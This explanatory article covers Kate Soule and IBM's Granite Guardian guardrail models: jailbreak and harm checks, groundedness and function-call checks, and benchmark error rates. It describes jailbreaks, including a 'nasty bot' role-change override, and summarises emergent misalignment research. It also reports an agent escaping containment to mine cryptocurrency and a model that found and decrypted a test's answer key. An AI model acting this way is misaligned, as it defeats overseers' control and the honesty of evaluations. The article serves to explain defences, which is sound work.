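# Kate Soule on guardrail models, Granite Guardian and responsible enterprise AI

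## Who is Kate Soule, and what is a guardrail model?

Kate Soule directs technical product management for Granite, IBM's family of open language models. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents or hold a conversation. Since 2024 Soule has argued, in interviews, podcasts and product announcements, that a company using a language model should run separate models, called guardrail models, alongside it to check what goes into it and what comes out. IBM's guardrail models are called Granite Guardian and are part of the Granite family.

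### From consulting to Granite

Soule earned a bachelor's degree in statistics at Cornell University, then built AI systems for clients as a senior consultant at Deloitte. She next did an MBA at MIT Sloan, where she studied ways of explaining the results of AI and machine learning to people without technical training. These details come from *Kate Soule*, an undated staff biography from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab.

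She started at IBM on the commercial side of research. An older IBM Research biography describes her as a senior manager leading business strategy for the Exploratory AI team, which included the MIT-IBM lab. Her group looked for market uses for experimental technology and managed outside companies' funding of the lab's research.

In March 2025, on the independent podcast Practical AI, Soule called herself an odd duck at the lab because she has no PhD and no research background, though she worked as a data scientist for most of her consulting years. That describes her role fairly but is a little modest, since the IBM Research page also lists a 2023 paper on routing tasks among language models. She was already working among researchers in the field when OpenAI showed in late 2022 what a language model could do with enough computing power, and she helped set up the programme that became Granite.

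Kate Soule gave her title as director of technical product management for Granite in an October 2025 video interview with the analyst firm RedMonk. She has the same title in the byline she shares with Bergmann on *IBM Granite 4.0*, the announcement of that generation of models. A product manager helps decide what a product should do and for whom, so Soule is well placed to explain why IBM built guardrail models and how it expects customers to use them. She is a less direct source on how accurate they are, which has to be measured.

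### A building block and its companions

IBM introduced Granite in 2023. In 2024, Bradley Shimmin, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, wrote that IBM had not tried to match the largest models of OpenAI and Anthropic. IBM's first two Granite models each had 13 billion parameters and could run on a single graphics processor. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Soule starts her explanation of them with the equation of a straight line, y = mx + b, in which the slope m is a parameter. A language model has billions of parameters.

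The models have stayed small. Granite 4.2, which IBM released in August 2026, comes in versions of 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters, according to IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*. IBM publishes the weights (the parameters themselves) under a permissive licence, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own machines. The models are intended for businesses that want to automate fairly ordinary jobs, such as sorting documents, extracting names and dates or answering staff questions. Soule said on Practical AI that a model of 8 billion parameters or fewer could handle about 80% of business uses, but she was applying the eighty-twenty rule and cited no survey or measurement.

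She describes a language model as a building block. Before such models, a company that wanted software to classify complaints and summarise contracts would collect data and train a separate model for each job. One language model can do both with very few labelled examples. Soule said IBM organised its own work on the same principle, with a single group in IBM Research building Granite and many IBM products using it.

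Granite models are meant to be combined with other models. Some models in the Granite family handle other kinds of data, such as images or series of measurements over time. Others are companion models, which assist a main model. The embedding models help to search documents, and the Guardian models monitor the conversation. Soule extends this idea to competitors' products. In the RedMonk interview, she described small models handling the simple steps of a task while larger ones, from companies such as Mistral and Anthropic, handle the hard ones.

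This picture suits a company that specialises in small models, and a reader can doubt her figure of 80% but still accept the rest. By April 2026 IBM was presenting its whole range this way. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* notes that even the most powerful AI systems rarely rely on one model. If a deployed system already has several parts, adding one that only does checking is a small change.

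### One question through a company chatbot

Suppose an employee asks her company's internal chatbot, "How much paid parental leave can I take in my first year here?" The right answer is none, because the company's current policy allows 12 weeks, but only after a year of service.

Her question is the prompt, the text that the system receives from a user. It is harmless, but users can type anything into the same box. Another employee might make a plainly harmful request, such as asking for help writing threats to a colleague. A third might try a jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model ignore its safety training. Soule gave an example on Practical AI in which someone tells an assistant that it is no longer Kate's agent but "a nasty bot" with a different job.

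A guardrail model can check each prompt and flag the bad ones. IT Brew's *Want an agent?* (2025) reported a discussion among IBM specialists at the company's Manhattan offices about a Gatorade website that lets customers design a water bottle by typing any description. Manish Goyal of IBM Consulting said that a system should reject offensive prompts before they reach the language model and should also filter the results. Soule speaks of guardrails running "in parallel" with the main model. These descriptions can lead to different designs. Running the check in parallel avoids the delay of checking every prompt first, but the main model may begin to answer before the check finishes.

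Once the prompt is through, the chatbot searches the company's files, because the general text used to train the main model probably didn't include this company's leave policy. It gives the model the most promising passages along with the question, and the model uses them to answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The search usually relies on an embedding model, which converts each passage into a list of numbers so that software can find the passages closest in meaning to the question. IBM's *AI misinformation* calls RAG one of the most popular ways to make a model less likely to hallucinate, which means to make up content and present it as fact.

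RAG introduces its own risk, because the search may return the wrong passage. A search for "leave" might find the rules on sick leave or the instructions for leaving the building during a fire. If the passage does not help answer the question, the main model may guess. A guardrail model can compare the passage with the question and report that they do not match.

The main model then writes its answer. Even with the right page, it might tell the employee that she can take 12 weeks at once, omitting the condition about a year of service, or it might invent an exception for managers. Both answers lack groundedness, meaning that the documents given to the model don't fully support them. To test for groundedness, a guardrail model needs both the answer and the retrieved passage.

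A groundedness check tests whether the passage supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. If the search had found an old policy that gave every new employee eight weeks, the answer "eight weeks" would be grounded but wrong, and the check would pass it. A model may also produce a correct figure from its general training that isn't in the passage, and the check would flag it. The check protects a company from a model that departs from its documents, but the company is still responsible for keeping those documents up to date.

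The finished answer may also be biased, for instance by assuming that only mothers take parental leave. Or it may be accurate but not answer the question, explaining how to apply for leave without saying how much there is. Shimmin's account of Granite Guardian at its release covers most of these checks: jailbreaks, harmful content and, for RAG, whether the passage is relevant, whether the answer is grounded in it, and whether the answer addresses the question.

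A chatbot that can also act needs one more check. If the employee asks how many days of holiday she has left, the system must query the personnel database, because no policy document contains that number. It does this through a function call, a structured request that an AI agent uses to access an outside tool or database. An agent is a system that carries out tasks in several steps, while a simple chatbot only replies. The model fills in the fields of the request from the conversation, and it can make up an entry as easily as it can make up a statement in a reply.

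In Soule's example, an agent looking up her record in a database should enter her name and Cambridge, Massachusetts. If it enters Cambridge, England, the database returns the wrong information and the agent treats it as correct. This kind of error is harder for a person to catch than a false sentence, because the user normally never sees the request. A guardrail model can compare the entries with the conversation before the system sends them.

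### Safety alignment and outside guardrails

The main model in this chatbot has some built-in protection because developers give most language models safety alignment, which is training to refuse harmful requests. Even without a guardrail model, it may well refuse an employee who asks for help with a threatening letter. The same parameters produce this refusal and every other answer, and a jailbreak is an attempt to get the model to comply instead of refusing.

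A guardrail model is separate from the main model. It has its own parameters and does not try to answer the employee. It checks a piece of text for a given risk, and the surrounding software uses the result to block the message, prompt the main model again, or alert a person. IBM makes Granite Guardian by fine-tuning Granite, which means training the finished model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, in this case about detecting risks. Because the guardrail is separate, a company can replace its main model and keep the checks. Soule says Granite Guardian can work beside any model, including one from OpenAI.

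Alignment and guardrails overlap on harmful requests and much less elsewhere. The employee who hears that she can take 12 weeks at once has asked for nothing improper, so a model that refuses every dangerous request could still give her that answer. Catching the mistake requires comparing two texts, which is a different skill from refusing. However, alignment stays with a model wherever it runs, while an outside guardrail protects only the applications in which someone has installed it. Soule treats the two as layers of one defence and does not offer guardrails as a substitute for alignment.

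IBM sometimes uses the word "guardrails" more broadly. *What are AI guardrails?* includes company policies and monitoring, and compares guardrails to highway barriers, which keep a car on course without slowing it down. That comparison is too favorable to guardrail models, because running a second model takes computing power, and the employee waits longer if the chatbot holds back each answer until the check is complete. A guardrail model can also block a harmless question or let a harmful one through.

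### Where Granite Guardian came from

IBM did not invent the guardrail model. When Chris Benson, the host of Practical AI, suggested that IBM's approach was fairly unusual, Soule replied that others had done it first and that IBM had built on ideas from the open-source community. She did not name the others, but Shimmin described IBM as keeping pace with competitors such as Meta, whose guardrail model is Llama Guard.

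IBM released Granite Guardian 3.0 on 21 October 2024 as part of Granite 3.0, in versions with 2 and 8 billion parameters (IBM, 2024). In the paper *Granite Guardian*, IBM's researchers claim that it covers more kinds of risk, including hallucination, than earlier open-source guardrails. Soule similarly says that detectors for harm and bias are common in other guardrail models, and that IBM began to develop its own approach with later additions such as the check on function calls.

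### The record of her views

Soule has made most of her public remarks about guardrails while presenting an IBM product, often through a channel that IBM owns or pays for. She has co-written announcements, and *Granite 4 bets big on small models*, an article from IBM's news operation, quotes her on the new release's efficiency. IBM sponsored the RedMonk video. She has also appeared on "Mixture of Experts", IBM's podcast about AI news. IBM's page for an October 2024 episode, *Granite 3.0, NVIDIA Nemotron, Perplexity fundraising*, carries a notice that the opinions are solely those of the participants. Her remarks there are therefore not official IBM policy, but she is still not a disinterested observer of Granite, whose development was the episode's first subject.

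She also gave interviews on outside channels, including the trade press and, in March 2025, an industry analyst's podcast, Lopez Research's *AI with Maribel Lopez* (2025). The Practical AI interview, from the same month, is the most useful for understanding her thinking about guardrails, because Benson asked how IBM had arrived at the idea and she answered at length. He was a friendly interviewer who told her he loved the notion of building guardrails into a larger system, and he did not ask how often Granite Guardian makes mistakes.

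## Where does Soule think safety checks belong in a deployed AI system?

Soule wants safety checks at several points in a deployed system. The main model has its own safety alignment, and a guardrail model checks the text going in and coming out. She also wants protection in the software that connects an agent to its tools and data, so that users cannot see other people's private records or override the developer's instructions.

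### Layers of checks

On Practical AI, Soule called Granite Guardian a "governance layer" that works alongside the main model. A separate layer gives a company one place to apply its rules, whichever model generates the answers. *Building Trustworthy, Dependable AI at Scale* (Sosa, 2026) describes IBM software that follows this pattern, the Guardrail Manager in watsonx.governance, IBM's product for overseeing AI systems. A company sets a rule once and reuses it across its applications. When the software detects a risk, it can block or mask the response.

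Soule takes the idea of layers from cybersecurity. She told Benson that IBM Research has a large presence in that field and that some of the field's problems closely resemble those of language models. She concluded that a robust system always needs layers of security, partly because a model's own safety alignment can fail.

She had made the same argument a few weeks earlier in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BeeAI agents, Granite 3.2 and emergent misalignment*, an episode of IBM's Mixture of Experts podcast. The host, Tim Hwang, asked whether a new paper on fine-tuning was "the triumph of the Guardian model", since developers apparently could not make a model safe by itself. Soule answered that safety always needs "a systems-based approach" with several layers of checks, a practice she traced to more than 50 years of cybersecurity. She got part of the paper's finding wrong, but her case for guardrails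 doesn't depend on it, because she treated the two as separate points.

### Risk depends on the application

In October 2025, Soule gave another reason for putting checks in the deployed system during a podcast panel's discussion of insurance. The panel was discussing *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an essay proposing that insurers push AI companies to adopt standards and accept audits. According to the transcript in Learning Library's *Halloween AI Roundup*, Soule thought the essay missed that so much of AI risk is "use case specific". She called insuring general models naive but supported rules for a particular medical application. She also rejected the essay's premise that superintelligence is coming and wanted attention on nearer risks. Her point about applications doesn't depend on that disagreement, since a more capable model would still do different kinds of damage in a hospital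 and in a payroll office.

The same reasoning favours checks that each company sets for itself. A salary figure belongs in a payroll tool but not in a chatbot open to all staff, and the developer of a general model cannot know which of these a customer is building.

The panel then discussed an OpenAI post on how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 people if ChatGPT has 800 million users, the figure given by another panellist, Chris Hay. Soule was glad that OpenAI had consulted clinicians, but she noticed that it reported a 65% reduction in harmful responses without giving the starting rate. If half of the responses had been harmful before, 17.5% still would be, compared with 0.35% if the starting rate had been 1%.

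She also worried that OpenAI's improvements to ChatGPT might not reach the endpoints, the connections other companies use to build their own products on OpenAI's models. A company that builds a support line this way can't assume that ChatGPT's protections come with the model, so it needs its own checks.

One of the panellists also disliked OpenAI's practice of moving distressed users to a safer model, and preferred safety designed in from the start to safety "tacked on at the end". The same complaint could apply to guardrail models, because a company can add one to a system it designed with little thought for safety. Soule would presumably answer that a guardrail is only one layer. The main model still needs good alignment, so it matters how well that alignment survives when a company changes the model.

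### The emergent misalignment paper

Hwang was referring to *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned safety-aligned models on programming answers that contained security holes and didn't warn the user about them. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025), a follow-up study from Princeton, the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programmers.

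Betley and colleagues also ran controls to find out what had caused the change. They trained some models on secure code. They trained others on the same insecure code but rewrote the user's request to give a legitimate purpose, such as teaching or testing a security scanner. Neither control produced the broad misbehaviour, so the effect depended on the request as well as the flawed code.

Kaoutar El Maghraoui, an IBM research scientist on the panel, misread the paper as showing that models trained to program better had also become better at writing malicious code. Soule, who focused on the paper's controls, said the result had not surprised her, because fine-tuning makes a model's alignment brittle. She said that any fine-tuning broke some of the safety alignment, but that the malicious version "totally wiped out" the rest, while the educational version preserved most of it.

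Soule had the main contrast right but overstated both sides of it. She described some damage in the controls, but Giordani reports that the effects did not arise there at all. And a model can give harmful answers to a range of general questions without having lost all of its alignment. Other research supports her more general point about brittleness. Qi and colleagues (2024), whom Giordani cites, found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety alignment even when the new training data is harmless, though harmful data weakens it more.

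Soule also offered an explanation. Developers usually teach safety with large batches of examples in which the model declines a request. If a company then trains the model to stop declining requests in one area, she argued, the model may well stop declining them elsewhere. If the new training only changes what counts as being helpful, more of the original alignment survives. This explanation fits the educational control well. It fits the harmful version less well, because those examples also taught the model to give flawed code to users who didn't know it was flawed, which is closer to betraying a user than to complying with a harmful request.

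Giordani's experiments give Soule's broader picture some support. They compared three versions of the Qwen programming model: the base model before any alignment, the aligned model, and the aligned model after fine-tuning on insecure code. One test measured how likely each version was to answer a question about what it would wish for with a wish to kill dangerous humans. The aligned model gave that reply a much lower probability than the other two, whose probabilities were very similar. After the words "I wish I could", the aligned model favoured continuations such as "help", while the other two also gave weight to words such as "control" and "erase". Giordani concludes that the fine-tuning had worn away the earlier alignment and let the base model's tendencies return.

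Giordani also tested whether the stated purpose of the code affects what a model learns. During training, each example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, which researchers call the gradient. Giordani computed gradients for the insecure examples and the educational ones, and the two sets often pushed in unrelated or opposite directions although their answers were identical. The purpose given in the request had changed what the model would learn from the same code. This agrees with Soule's emphasis on intent, but the experiments covered a single family of models, and Giordani doesn't present the gradients as proof of what caused the misbehaviour.

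These findings matter for IBM's customers because many of them are likely to fine-tune. Soule said on Practical AI that the true value of generative AI lies in taking small open models, building on them and customising them. A customer who does so may unknowingly weaken the refusals that IBM trained into Granite. The customer's fine-tuning doesn't change a separate guardrail model. But a guardrail that screens for hateful or violent text might catch the toxic answers in this experiment and still miss the insecure code, which looks like any other code.

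Soule expects fine-tuning to become less important. She pointed to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each input. She suggested that developers could reserve or add parameters for a customer's changes and leave most of the original alignment intact. She cited no experiment to support this forecast.

### How much a second layer adds

The argument for layers depends on how well the guardrail model handles the attempts that get past the main model. In an invented example, 1,000 jailbreak attempts reach a chatbot and the main model refuses 950 of them. A guardrail model, tested by itself on the same 1,000, catches 80%. If it does equally well on the 50 that got past the main model, it catches 40 of them, and the overall failure rate falls from 5% to 1%.

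This result assumes that the two models fail independently, so that an attack which fools one is no more likely than any other to fool the other. The guardrail misses 200 of the 1,000 attempts, and those 200 could include all 50 that beat the main model. In that case 50 get through and the guardrail has added nothing. The calculation is:

attacks that succeed = total attacks × share that beat the main model × share of those that also beat the guardrail

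If the guardrail's failures are independent of the main model's, it misses 20% of the attacks that beat the main model, so 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 10 get through. If the failures overlap completely, it misses all of those attacks and 50 get through. If it catches 40% of them, 30 get through. The guardrail's headline accuracy is 80% in all three cases, so a buyer can't use that figure to work out the benefit.

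Some overlap is likely, because an attack that hides its meaning in a rare language or an elaborate story is difficult for any language model to interpret. An attacker who knows which guardrail a company uses can also test prompts against it first. Open weights make this easier, because attackers can run the guardrail on their own hardware.

Granite Guardian is a fine-tuned Granite model, so when it monitors Granite, the two also start from much the same knowledge of language. If Granite learned little about a particular slang or poison, Granite Guardian may not recognise it either. But the guardrail has extra training in detecting risks, and when a prompt tells the chatbot to forget its instructions, its job is to treat that as evidence of an attack rather than as an order. The models' shared origin makes it more plausible that both will miss the same risks, but it doesn't show how often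 this happens.

A company can measure this by running the same attacks against both models and counting how many succeed against both. It could also pair Granite Guardian with a main model from another developer and see whether the count falls. IBM has invited outside researchers to break Granite with Granite Guardian switched on, which at least tests the two together.

The calculation covers only attacks that both layers try to stop, and leaves out the unsupported answers that a groundedness check may catch. Each extra check can also stop harmless messages. If a guardrail wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 ordinary questions, it would interrupt 1,000 of them, and a company has to weigh those interruptions against the attacks the guardrail prevents.

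### Permissions and protected instructions

Layers in computer security usually differ more than this. Someone who steals an office password may still need a code from the owner's phone, and even then can open only the folders the owner could. Soule's remarks about agents on Practical AI point to a layer of this kind. She described an agent that can open anybody's HR records even though she has permission to see only her own.

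Suppose an employee asks such an agent how much her manager earns, and the agent looks up the salary and tells her. The reply is polite, answers the question and matches the record, so it would pass checks for harm, relevance and groundedness. It is still a leak, because the employee has no right to the information.

Soule wanted to deal with this by designing the model and the agent framework together. The framework is the software that runs an agent by supplying its instructions, carrying out its function calls and returning the results. Her team was working with the developers of IBM's framework, BeeAI. She wanted the design to mark off data that the agent retrieves but the user isn't allowed to see, and to hide some of the developer's instructions from the user. She also wanted it to stop later prompts, such as one telling the agent that it is now "a nasty bot", from overriding certain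 instructions.

She did not say how this would work, and told Benson that she didn't want to give too much away. The framework could, for example, label each piece of text as coming from the developer, the user or a database. Developers could then train the model to give priority to the developer's text, even when a user announces new instructions.

But such training is another kind of alignment, and a clever prompt might defeat it. A permission that the framework enforces is stronger. If the framework queries the HR database with the employee's own access rights, the manager's salary never reaches the model, so no jailbreak can extract it from there. Instructions are harder to protect because the model can't work without them. The developer can keep passwords and private data out of the instructions, but must rely on training and guardrails to make the model follow them.

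IBM has also put some protection for private data in its output checks. The Guardrail Manager that Sosa describes checks for exposed sensitive data as well as jailbreaks and harmful content. This kind of check can mask a bank account number wherever one appears, but deciding whether to show a salary would also require information about who is asking and whose salary it is.

### Agents that act

Agents have become far more capable since Soule discussed them in March 2025. Three of her IBM colleagues discussed the risks in *AI code security*, a March 2026 episode of IBM's Mixture of Experts. They talked about a report from Alibaba that an agent had broken out of its containment and started mining cryptocurrency. They also discussed a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to find obscure information on the web. The model reasoned that it was probably taking a test, found the answer key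 and decrypted it.

Neither agent had to write anything offensive to do this. Searching for a file and decrypting it are ordinary steps in many programming jobs, so a guardrail that judged each message separately would find little to flag. The problem becomes clear only when someone compares the whole series of steps with the task the agent was given.

El Maghraoui described a related problem with OpenAI's Codex Security, an agent that searches a company's software for vulnerabilities. It needs permission to read the code, run it and eventually change it. An attacker who took over the agent would gain the same access. She suggested companies might need another agent solely to monitor the first, and her colleague Sandi Besen said such agents were already common.

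A supervising agent extends Soule's layers from single messages to behaviour over time. The calculation about shared failures applies to it too, especially if both agents use the same underlying model. The supervisor needs much less access than the agent it watches. It has to be able to read a record of the other agent's actions and stop that agent, but it doesn't need to edit the company's software.

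Checking text remains useful because an agent acts on outside systems largely by writing function calls, and software can hold a call until it has been checked. In Soule's Cambridge example, the check catches an entry that doesn't match the conversation. But a manager might tell an agent to delete the files of everyone who left the company last year. The agent's request would list the right names, and the check would find nothing invented. The request would still be a serious mistake if the law required the company to keep those files for six years. To prevent it, the company would need a rule about deleting records, an agent account without permission to delete them, or a person who has to approve the request first.

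## How does Granite Guardian detect harmful content and unsupported answers, and how well?

For each check, a company gives Granite Guardian a piece of text and a definition of one risk, and the model answers "Yes" if it detects the risk and "No" if it doesn't. The December 2024 paper *Granite Guardian* describes how IBM's researchers built and tested the first version. Soule isn't an author, but the researchers thank her in the acknowledgements.

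### How a question becomes a score

Each check uses a template that begins with an instruction to act as a safety agent and judge either the user's message or the assistant's. The message follows, then the definition of the risk, then a request for a yes-or-no answer. For a groundedness check, the software also inserts the passage that the chatbot retrieved. Because the definition is part of the input, a company can write its own without retraining the model, though IBM advises testing it first.

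A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens, and it calculates a probability for each possible next token. Granite Guardian's software takes the 20 likeliest candidates for the first token of the answer. It adds up the probabilities of every variant of "yes", such as "Yes" and "YES", and does the same for "no". The score is then:

probability of risk = total for "yes" ÷ (total for "yes" + total for "no")

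If the probabilities of the variants of "yes" add up to 0.60 and those of "no" to 0.20, the probability of risk is 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75. With the standard threshold of 0.5, the software flags the text. A children's education company might lower the threshold to 0.3 and accept more false alarms, while a publisher of crime fiction might raise it to 0.9. The score ranks texts by apparent risk, but a score of 0.75 doesn't guarantee that three in four such texts are harmful.

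### What the model learned from

The researchers defined a general category of harm and six narrower ones: social bias, jailbreaking, violence, profanity, sexual content and unethical behaviour. They count "How can I figure out the pin code to a phone?" as a harmful prompt, although someone who forgot their own PIN might ask the same question. *Granite Guardian* acknowledges that judging a text often requires knowing who wrote it and why.

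To teach the model these categories, the team took prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and collected answers from three language models, which gave them 7,000 pairs. Three people labelled each pair independently. The 18 annotators whose details the paper lists all lived in the United States, so the labels may fit American ideas of what is offensive better than other people's. The annotators agreed least about jailbreaks, with an agreement score on prompts of 0.725, compared with 0.894 for unethical behaviour. This suggests that some of the model's mistakes are on cases where people also disagree. The team then ran an early version of Granite Guardian on new examples and sent the annotators 1,000 on which it was nearly undecided.

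The researchers also used Mixtral, a family of open models from Mistral, to write synthetic examples. Some were harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to smash a ball in tennis. Others disguised a harmful request with one or more of 24 strategies, such as splitting the request into harmless-looking fragments and asking the chatbot to put them together.

IBM made the final Granite Guardian models by fine-tuning the instruction-following versions of Granite 3.0, because these worked better than the base models. The researchers suspect that safety training had already taught these versions to tell acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. If so, Granite Guardian and Granite rely partly on the same safety training, which is another reason they might miss the same attacks.

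### Three checks on an answer from documents

Granite Guardian has three checks for RAG. It checks the retrieved passage for context relevance, and the reply for groundedness and answer relevance.

One example the researchers used to generate training data shows clearly how these differ. The passage describes Peggy Seeger as an American folksinger who has lived in Britain for more than 30 years and was married to the singer Ewan MacColl. It also gives MacColl's real name, James Henry Miller. The question is "What nationality was James Henry Miller's wife?"

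A chatbot might reply that Seeger has lived in Britain for more than 30 years. The passage supports this, so the reply passes the groundedness check, but it fails on answer relevance because it doesn't give her nationality. A reply that she was British would pass on answer relevance but fail the groundedness check because it contradicts the passage. If the user had asked for the name of Seeger's father, the passage itself would have failed on context relevance.

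To produce many such examples, the team started from public collections of questions with known answers and prompted a language model to write the faulty versions. These generated errors are probably more clear-cut than those of real chatbots, which often get most of an answer right but include one wrong detail, such as a date.

### Checking a function call

Soule illustrates the function-call check with an example in which a user asks an agent for the record of Kate Soule in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The agent prepares a request to the personnel database with fields for name, city and country, but enters "United Kingdom" as the country. Granite Guardian receives the conversation, the proposed request and a description of the tools the agent may use. The request has the right format, but the country conflicts with what the user asked for, so Granite Guardian should answer "Yes", meaning that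 the request contains a hallucination.

In a simpler case from IBM's documentation, a user wants the first 15 comments on a video, and the agent puts the video's number in the field "video_id" when the tool expects "aweme_id". Ordinary software could catch that by comparing the request with the tool's list of fields. The Cambridge error is harder to catch, because doing so requires knowing that Massachusetts isn't in the United Kingdom.

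The check also needs information in the conversation to compare the request with. If the user had written only "Kate Soule in Cambridge", nothing would rule out Cambridge, England. A careful agent would ask which Cambridge the user meant, but a guardrail that looks only for contradictions could let the request through.

### What each version added

Version 3.0, released in October 2024, checked for harm and for the three RAG risks. Soule promised that month that a check on function calls would follow, and version 3.1 added it. The hosting page *granite guardian 3.1 8b* (2024) dates that model to 17 December 2024 and lists function-call hallucinations among the risks it detects.

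Version 3.2, released in early 2025, added smaller models and a confidence rating in words, so that a company could treat a low-confidence "Yes" differently from a high-confidence one. In her spoken accounts of this release, Soule mistakenly credited it with function-call detection, which had come with 3.1, and conflated two of its models. One has 5 billion parameters and is a thinned-down version of the 8-billion-parameter 3.1 model. The other is a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion parameters, of which about 800 million are active for any input. The guardrail paper *AprielGuard* (2025) lists them separately.

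Version 3.3 followed in 2025 with an optional "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Like earlier versions, it could also apply a company's own criteria, but it did so poorly. Improving this was the main aim of version 4.1, which IBM fine-tuned from Granite 4.1 and released in April 2026. A company can now check replies for things that have little to do with safety, such as whether they follow a formatting rule or stay under a set length. Version 4.1 is still current, and IBM Research announced no new Guardian model with Granite 4.2 in August.

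### How accurate is it?

The 2024 paper measured accuracy mainly by area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen harmful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On a pool of public datasets, the larger 3.0 model scored 0.871, compared with 0.841 for the best version of Meta's Llama Guard and 0.772 for the best version of Google's ShieldGemma. The comparison put ShieldGemma at a disadvantage, because IBM's researchers gave it only its policy on dangerous content even though the datasets also contain hate speech and sexual material.

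For groundedness, the same model averaged 0.854 across nine datasets of summaries, dialogue and paraphrases. It came second to MiniCheck, a specialised fact-checking model that scored 0.873. This is a respectable result for a general detector, but answers drawn from a company's files may be harder or easier to check than news summaries.

In 2025, Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places on GuardBench, an independent ranking of guardrails. According to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, the top two scored 86% and 85%, while models from Nvidia and Meta scored 82% or less.

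Both results concern models that IBM has since replaced. IBM Research's model card, *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, compares the current model with its predecessors on two other measures, F1 and balanced accuracy. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the model flags, and it is high only when both are high. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty items the model catches and the share of sound items it passes, so guessing scores 0.5 however rare the faults are. The figures below are for the models without the thinking mode.

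| Version | Harm (F1) | Groundedness (balanced accuracy) | Function calls (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 3.2, 5 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 3.3, 8 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 4.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

On these tests, harm detection has barely changed since December 2024. The function-call check has improved the most, from not much better than guessing to fairly useful. Groundedness scores vary widely across the 11 datasets. Version 4.1 scores 0.89 on one but only 0.60 on ExpertQA, which uses questions from specialists, so a law firm or a hospital shouldn't rely on the average score.

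The gain on custom criteria is much larger. One test measures how well a model judges whether a reply obeys instructions such as putting the whole answer in quotation marks. Version 3.3 scored 0.458, worse than guessing, and version 4.1 scored 0.844. Granite 4.1 without the extra guardrail training scored 0.569 when prompted to do the same job, so most of the improvement comes from that training. On a second test, which uses human labels and requirements closer to ordinary requests, version 4.1 scored 0.706.

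The thinking mode makes little difference to accuracy. It slightly lowers the scores for harm and function calls and raises the groundedness score from 0.760 to 0.764. It can still help a person reviewing a flag, but IBM Research warns that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

IBM's product page, *Granite*, claims that Guardian 4.1 outperforms similar models on standard benchmarks and mentions jailbreaks, profanity and hallucinations. The table that follows instead shows how well the model picks the best of several answers to problems in mathematics, programming and instruction following. Version 4.1 leads with 70.29 against 68.67 for the runner-up, but that is very little evidence of whether it catches a threatening message.

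Outside tests are therefore important, but there are few recent ones. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, September 2026) compared 35 guardrail models but left out Granite Guardian. *Semalith v1.4* (July 2026) included it, but used version 3.3 and promoted a competing classifier. Granite Guardian beat that classifier on several tests of harmful requests, including ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, where its F1 was 0.69 against 0.22. But it wrongly flagged 54.9% of 532 harmless items from another dataset, BeaverTails, compared with 47.4% for the competing classifier.

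The paper describes those items as financial content, which is odd because BeaverTails is a general collection of replies to provocative questions. An assistant that answers staff questions about holidays would see far fewer borderline cases, so a false-alarm rate of 55% is very unlikely there. The result still shows that Granite Guardian can wrongly flag harmless replies on sensitive subjects, which would worry me more in a clinic than in a payroll office.

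### What the error rates mean in use

Every guardrail has to balance missing harmful content against flagging harmless content. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark published in September, found that Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless items and missed 34.5% of harmful ones. WildGuard, another open guardrail, wrongly flagged 13.1% and missed 10.9%. General-purpose language models wrongly flagged an average of 32.9% of harmless items on the same task, which supports the case for a specialised model.

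Such percentages can mislead when harmful messages are rare. Suppose a company's chatbot receives 100,000 messages and 500 of them are harmful. A guardrail catches 85% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

harmful messages caught = 500 × 0.85 = 425

false alarms = 99,500 × 0.05 = 4,975

The guardrail misses 75 harmful messages and raises 5,400 flags, of which only about one in 13 is correct. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each flag needs 45 hours to check them all. If the software instead blocks every flagged message automatically, it blocks nearly 5,000 harmless ones.

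The rates in that example are invented, but IBM's 2024 figures give a similar result. With false alarms at about 10%, the larger 3.0 model caught 68% of harmful texts. On the same 100,000 messages, that would mean 340 correct flags and 9,950 false ones. At the standard threshold, 78% of the model's flags were correct in IBM's test, but about two in five of the texts in that test were harmful, a far higher share than in the example. The model would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary office messages than on benchmark texts, many of which researchers chose because they are confusing. A company can check this by running the guardrail on a sample of its own messages before letting it block anything.

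Groundedness flags are more likely to be right, because unsupported answers are more common than threats. If 100 of 1,000 answers are unsupported, a check that catches 76% of them and passes 76% of the supported ones (a balanced accuracy of 0.76) will flag 76 answers correctly and 216 wrongly, so about one flag in four is correct. That may be good enough to make the chatbot try again, but not to justify telling a user that an answer is false. These calculations all assume ordinary users, but a determined attacker can often find wording that evades a detector.

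### Language and delay

IBM trained and tested Granite Guardian only in English. Its high ranking on GuardBench, which includes other languages, suggests that some of its ability carries over to them, but a company would have to test each language it uses. This limit matters more because IBM Research says its newest Granite embedding model supports searches in more than 200 languages. A company could build a chatbot that finds the right passage in Polish, then check the answer with a guardrail that IBM has never tested in Polish.

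Oblakov and colleagues found that another guardrail, Llama Guard 3, missed 43% of harmful requests in plain Russian. They wrote the test and make a competing guardrail designed for Russian, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

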